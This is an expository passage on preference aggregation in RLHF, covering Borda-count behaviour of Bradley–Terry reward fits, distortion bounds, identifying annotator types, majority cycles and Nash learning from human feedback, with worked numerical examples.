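When there are more than two responses, the reward from a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by a voting rule called *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random response from the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result for unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any reward.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, a small change in the reward of response y doesn't change the loss, so the model's average predicted win probability for y must equal y's actual average, which is its Borda count. All responses face the same mix of opponents, so a higher reward means a higher predicted average. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

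The Borda ranking matches the reward ranking if everyone shares one Bradley–Terry reward, but if people have different rewards, it can depend on which responses are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
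| Reward for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. With c = 1, it beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons and response 3 in 52.0%, while response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%. Comparisons with response 3 therefore help response 1 more than response 2. If response 3 makes up 2% of the data and the other two appear equally often, the fit ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first, even with unlimited data. The ranking changes because the data don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the fit depends on which pairs people compare, as described earlier.

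Adding near-copies of response 3 would have the same effect as comparing it more often. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Developers can remedy this by giving less weight in the fit to responses with many close neighbors, but they then have to decide what counts as close.

Borda count can also favor a response that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time, so the fit ranks it first.

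Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of comparisons matters by estimating different groups' rewards from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the model used to turn survey answers into rewards.

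Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can still rank responses by average reward when people disagree. This holds if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The difference between two responses' deviations then has a symmetric distribution, so a majority with a weak preference can't be opposed by a minority with a strong one, as in the 70/30 example.

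One proposed way to detect hidden context is to have the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. It was tested on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of the new model's predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can show where judges disagree, but it can't recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

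### How much average reward can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. They define the *distortion* of a training method as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

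The bounds depend on R = 1/c, the largest possible utility gap in noise units. They assume unlimited data and a policy that can give any mixture of responses to each prompt.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | between about R and a multiple of R² | at least exponential in R, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning, explained below | about R/2 | about R/2 |
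| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about R/2 | at least about R/2 |

In the 70/30 example with R = 4, the majority gives A a utility of 0.25 and B 0, while the minority gives A 0 and B 1. The average utility is 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so a method that picks A has a ratio of about 1.7. The exact lower bound on any method's worst-case ratio is (R/2) × (1 + e^(−R))/(1 − e^(−R)), or about 2.07 at R = 4, so some populations give a higher ratio than this one.

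Noise in people's choices helps limit distortion. Without it, the distortion of any voting rule would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses. With Bradley–Terry choices, neither bound for Nash learning depends on the number of responses. But R/2 grows as the noise shrinks, so the guarantee is still weak when choices are nearly error-free.

These bounds describe worst cases, and a real population may be far from them. But they show that a KL limit can make a reward model perform much worse. Nash learning doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee compares it with the best policy within the same limit.

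### What information about annotators restores

Shirali and colleagues aim to maximize average reward. They show that a weighted average is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives a definite answer from preference data. Each person's choices determine her reward only up to an added constant. These constants don't affect how responses rank by average reward, but they could affect which response is best for the worst-off group.

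The learner can improve on DPO if it has pairs of labels from the same person, even without knowing who she is. In the 70/30 example, suppose each person compares A and B twice, with independent errors. Both answers favor A 37% of the time, against 0.517² = 27% if everyone had the same reward. The excess reveals disagreement, and the learner can use it to estimate the variance V of the reward gap across people. It then corrects the probability in the DPO loss:

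pooled probability ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × V,

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic curve.

The correction is only approximate. At the true average gap in the 70/30 example, ordinary DPO predicts that people pick A 38% of the time and the corrected formula predicts 43%, but the actual figure is 52%. The corrected formula falls short partly because the estimate of V treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which gives 1.9 here instead of the true 5.25. This may also explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results in simulations when they made the correction stronger than their theory suggests.

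With a label from every type of person for every pair, a learner can find the optimal policy exactly. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose type u has a reward gap of g(u) between A and B. The probability that all types pick A is the product of the terms σ(g(u)), and the probability that all pick B is the product of the terms σ(−g(u)). Since σ(g)/σ(−g) = e^g, the odds of a unanimous choice of A over a unanimous choice of B are

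e^(sum of all the gaps g(u)).

The logarithm of these odds is the number of types times the average gap, which is what the learner needs.

This method discards a lot of data. Suppose panels of ten people represent the 70/30 population, with seven from the majority and three from the minority. The gaps add up to 7 − 12 = −5, so a unanimous panel favors B at odds of 148 to 1. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so getting one takes about 100,000 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any such method that is sure to find the optimal policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

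A learner can use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results. This takes more training and storage, and requires enough data to fit each type's reward.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they produced the unanimous labels by repeating the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed. The results confirm that such labels help, but don't account for the effort of getting them.

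### Finding the types from choices alone

A learner that doesn't know people's types might try to infer them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible from one pairwise choice per person, however many people take part. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is the one by Chidambaram and colleagues.)

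The proof considers a population in which half the people have reward function r and half have −r. For any pair with a reward gap of g, the pooled probability is ½σ(g) + ½σ(−g) = ½. Every pair is evenly split whatever r is, so the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds the possibility that a dataset without a "no preference" option forces people to choose between responses they consider equal.

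Asking people to choose from three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the people give long, medium and short answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Each pairwise comparison is evenly split, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. But when people choose one of the three, medium answers get 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each, whereas each would get a third if nobody cared.

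Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. If each person chooses once from three responses, those choices determine the whole distribution of people's types, provided that rewards are linear in known features, the responses vary enough, people's types are unrelated to the responses they see, and the distribution does not have too many extreme values.

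Several pairwise choices per person can help too. The learner can calculate a person's feature weights from her preference probabilities if she makes enough varied choices, with at least as many comparisons as there are features. Finding the distribution of types is easier. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to find it under mild conditions.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice, and the learner sorted people into groups while training a policy for each group. When people chose among three options, the best policy for each of the opposed personalities predicted 58% of that personality's preferences, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose between two. For the third personality, pairwise choices did slightly better. All these results were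 well below the 71–77% the learner reached when it was given everyone's type, so the types may be identifiable in theory but hard to find in practice.

### Majorities that form a cycle

In these examples, everyone has a reward, so some response has the highest average even if the learner can't find it. A learner that sees only the pooled preferences may find that no reward fits them. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic example, with three equally large groups and three responses:

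| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward that matched these majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If people compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts an even split in every comparison.

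The earlier cycle among policies came from uncertain outcomes, whereas in this one each option is a single response and each person ranks the responses consistently. One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite the example of a judge who rates a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three.

The cycle shows only that no single reward explains the pooled choices. One option can still have the highest average reward. If group 1 values A at 10 and every other reward is between 0 and 2, A has the highest average, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A.

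### Nash learning

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, the learner works with the preference probabilities directly and doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe the aim as finding the policy π with the highest value of

the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′).

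Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to a response from π′. A policy beats a copy of itself half the time, so the minimum can't exceed ½. Von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that some policy reaches ½. The name refers to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. For a single prompt, the solution is the von Neumann winner mentioned earlier, which voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*.

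In the three-group example, a policy that always gives A loses to C two thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time loses at most half the time against any other policy. Against A, it wins (½ + ⅓ + ⅔)/3 = ½ of the comparisons.

In practice, the policy trains against earlier versions of itself. Developers usually add a KL penalty for each player, which also makes the equilibrium unique.

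If there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning without a KL penalty always chooses it. In the example with two groups and three responses, it picks response 2, which has the highest average reward, however often response 3 appears in the data. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, although adding near-copies can. But it also picks the medium summary, and in the 70/30 example it picks A, because 52% of people prefer A. Its distortion bound is the best possible only among methods that use anonymous comparisons.

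Nash learning therefore changes what "best policy" means. With a hidden reward, each policy has its own expected reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest. In Nash learning, the best policy is one that no available alternative beats more than half the time. It may have to be a random mixture, and it can change when new alternatives become available. Nash learning also doesn't assign it a value that measures how much better it is than the alternatives. The two definitions agree for a single prompt if everyone shares one Bradley–Terry reward and the policy can choose any response, but they can disagree when a policy's outcomes are uncertain or people's rewards differ.

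### Unbeaten policies in long tasks

Earlier versions of this approach for multi-step tasks compared entire histories. They worked only for tasks of limited length, and the best policy might depend on the full history. In 2026, Colaço Carr and colleagues extended the approach to tasks that never end, in a model they call a *Markov decision contest*.

In this model, the judge compares state-action pairs, such as hurrying in the hall and walking in the lounge. The preference margin M, introduced earlier, gives the strength of each preference and is positive when the first pair is preferred. Each policy spends some long-run share of its time on each state-action pair. To compare two policies, the learner averages M over these shares. A policy is optimal if its average margin is at least zero against every other policy.

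As before, if M is always the difference between two rewards, the optimal policies are those that earn the most reward. But the model also allows cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose its actions at random. They assume that each policy's long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it starts. The learner can then find an optimal policy by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. For the earlier problem with 20 states, 5 actions and about 95 trillion policies, the set has only 121 variables and 221 constraints. For larger problems, they use an iterative method whose error after K steps shrinks like 1/√K, and they tested a neural-network version on 13 tasks.

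The model is this efficient because it restricts the judge to comparing single moments. She therefore can't express a preference that depends on the order of events or on the whole trajectory.

### The case for a single reward

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why training on a single reward works well in practice even though it fails criteria that voting theorists consider basic. One criterion, *Condorcet consistency*, requires a method to rank a Condorcet winner first. In the example with two groups and three responses, response 2 is the Condorcet winner, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks response 1 first when all three responses appear equally often.

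Halpern and colleagues' explanation is that real datasets usually have at most one label for each pair. A Condorcet winner in such data has won every comparison, so raising its reward always improves the fit, and it ends up first. When pairs have several labels, they recommend replacing those labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, and they note that many developers already do this. The fitted reward then ranks responses by the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many others each one beats by majority vote. This rule is Condorcet consistent.

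This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person. A response that beats each of nine others 60% of the time is the population's Condorcet winner, but has only a 1% chance of winning all nine labels. A majority vote over many labels solves this problem but discards the choice frequencies, so a 52% majority counts the same as a 98% majority. Condorcet consistency also doesn't guarantee a high average reward, since the medium summary is a Condorcet winner.

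The argument also assumes that the model can raise one response's reward without affecting the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of features can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that best match the data overall may rank a unanimous pair wrongly.

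Another defense of using a single reward is that it does little harm when people mostly agree, and when they disagree, developers may want a compromise. Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because catering to the most extreme people could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be better than personalized ones where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

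The average reward is also open to question as a goal, because each person's choices reveal her reward gaps only in units of her own noise. In the 70/30 example, the minority's gap of 4 could mean that its members care four times as much as the majority, or that they care equally but choose more consistently. If they care equally, their true gap is 1 and their noise scale is ¼ instead of 1, so A has the higher average reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both cases produce identical comparisons, so even data labeled with everyone's type can't show that B is better unless we assume that everyone has the same noise scale.
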